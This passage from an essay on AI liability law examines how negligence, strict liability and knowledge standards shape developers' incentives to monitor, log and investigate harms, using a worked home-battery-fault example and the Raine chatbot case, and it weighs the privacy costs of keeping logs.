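Ramakrishnan does not think strict liability would solve the problem. A claimant would no longer need evidence of carelessness but would still need to prove causation, and the company would have more to lose from evidence of causation, because having been careful would be no defence. Suppose a developer is choosing between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model on its own servers, which record how people use it. If a criminal uses the published weights in a cyberattack, the victims may never prove which model he used. The developer therefore has a reason to publish the weights, which is the riskier choice. Under negligence, a jury could at least find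 that choice careless.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that good records of safety work reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that detailed records of good governance can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. In aviation, software makers must document their work so that regulators can audit it.

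OpenAI's defence in *Raine* gives the optimistic view some support. According to Ramakrishnan, the company's answer relies on its testing of GPT-4o, including tests related to users' mental health that it says the model passed. A company that had not tested its model could not make that argument.

But regulators require nuclear operators and aircraft makers to keep records, so their experience does not show what a company would do if keeping records were optional. Kierans and colleagues also cite a study that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. This happened despite regulation, and important safety problems persisted even though the formal procedures were in order. The two views are compatible, because records help a developer that expects them to show care, but a developer that expects bad news has a reason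 not to look for it.

A rule that requires actual knowledge makes the problem worse. Suppose two developers each run home agents that have 100 dangerous battery faults a year, and each fault will cause a $500,000 fire unless someone acts. The first developer monitors its systems, finds every fault and prevents 95 fires. The second doesn't monitor and prevents none. Every user was careless, so each can recover only by proving that the developer had the last clear chance.

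| Developer | Fires | Owes if the user must prove actual knowledge | Owes if "should have known" is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors | 5 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Does not monitor | 100 | $0 | $50 million |

The first developer prevents 95 fires but is the only one that pays under the actual-knowledge rule. The figures assume its five failures were careless and the claimants can prove their cases. Under comparative fault, the difference in what the developers pay would usually be smaller, because knowledge mainly affects a developer's share of the fault and any punitive damages.

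### Requiring developers to look

A should-have-known standard removes most of the reward for ignorance, even if proof is difficult, provided claimants succeed reasonably often. If claimants could prove in only 40 per cent of cases what a reasonable monitor would have found, the second developer would still owe $20 million, far more than the first.

It leaves part of the penalty for knowing about a danger in place. That seems fair for a developer that knew and did nothing, but it is harder on one that found the fault, began fixing it and was too slow. Under American evidence rules, a claimant generally cannot use a company's repairs after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. Extending that protection to internal investigations would encourage companies to look for faults, but it would also deprive claimants of the evidence they most need.

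Compulsory logs would make the should-have-known standard easier to apply. If a log records the battery's temperature rising for six hours, an expert can say when a reasonable monitor would have raised the alarm, even if nobody at the company was watching. But the penalty for breaking the logging rule must be large enough to make keeping logs worthwhile. In the earlier example, a developer without logs saved $150,000 per fire when the claimant bore the burden of proof, so a regulator that discovered one missing log in three would have to fine the developer more than $450,000 each time. A presumption in the claimant's lawsuit doesn't depend on a regulator discovering the gap, because the claimant finds out when he asks for the log.

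A logging rule can also produce useless records. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns that emphasizing procedure could lead to "accountability theatre", in which companies generate paperwork instead of making products safer. A legislator can reduce this risk by specifying which events to log, since a general duty to document safety would be easier to satisfy with a large volume of paperwork. For the home agent, these events might be the battery's temperature, each alert, each flag, and what the developer did in response.

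Ramakrishnan considers several stronger penalties that legislators could add to ordinary damages:

- a developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm;
- it could owe them if it did not employ competent, independent investigators;
- after certain catastrophes, directors and officers could be personally liable for failing to employ such investigators; and
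- a developer could face penalties for omitting a precaution that a comparable company used, if that precaution might well have prevented a catastrophe.

Extra damages are a good idea in principle, but they would have to be large, because a company that does not investigate is less likely to lose. Suppose the battery developer has a 50 per cent chance of losing $300,000 if it investigates and a 10 per cent chance if it does not. Not investigating then cuts its expected cost from $150,000 to $30,000. Because it would pay extra damages only one time in ten, they would have to be $1.2 million, four times the ordinary award, to cancel that $120,000 saving.

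They also cannot deter a company that couldn't pay them. If a start-up has $1 million in assets and owes $500,000 for each fire it causes, it loses no more from 100 fires than from two. Ramakrishnan adds that a company facing ruin may take greater risks to try to earn enough to survive. He doubts that any change to liability can fully correct these incentives, and wants the law to require developers to investigate, with officials or independent experts checking that they do. This requirement is the most direct answer to a developer that doesn't want to know what an investigation would find, because it applies before an accident and does not depend on a claimant winning. But it needs expert inspectors, and few people outside the developers have the expertise.

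### The privacy cost

More monitoring would expose more of people's lives. Readings from a home's heating and battery can reveal when the occupants sleep, when they go out and whether they are on holiday. This would be useful to a burglar, and might be useful to an employer or a former spouse's lawyer. As long as the developer stores the readings, it has to guard against hackers.

Users bear most of that cost, so a developer may keep too many logs. Suppose it serves a million homes and has ten disputed fires a year. If it bears the burden of proof, keeping logs reduces its expected liability under comparative fault from $3 million to $1.5 million. If each household would pay $5 a year to keep its full record private, users lose $5 million of privacy to save the developer $1.5 million. The developer's saving in court does not justify that loss, though safer batteries might.

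The developer could reduce this cost by recording only what it needs. A battery monitor needs temperature and voltage readings but not a microphone. The developer could also delete routine readings after a month and keep detailed records only for homes where it has flagged a fault. If it flags 1,000 homes a year, the long-term records cover one home in 1,000, and at the same $5 valuation their privacy cost is $5,000. It would also need to keep a sample of unflagged records to check whether the monitor was missing faults.

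A legislator could match the burden of proof to those limits. The developer would bear the burden if it lacked a record that the law required it to keep, but not if it had deleted one on the legal schedule or at the user's request. That would remove the reason to keep everything indefinitely. Protecting privacy this way would mean that some claimants lose because the developer properly deleted the evidence.

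Chatbots are harder to deal with because the evidence in a suicide case is the conversation itself, which reveals much more about the user than a record of overheating reveals about a battery's owner. A developer could keep the time, the model version and the safety score for longer than the text. Those records might prove that a filter raised an alarm and nobody responded, but they would not show whether the filter was right or what the chatbot replied.
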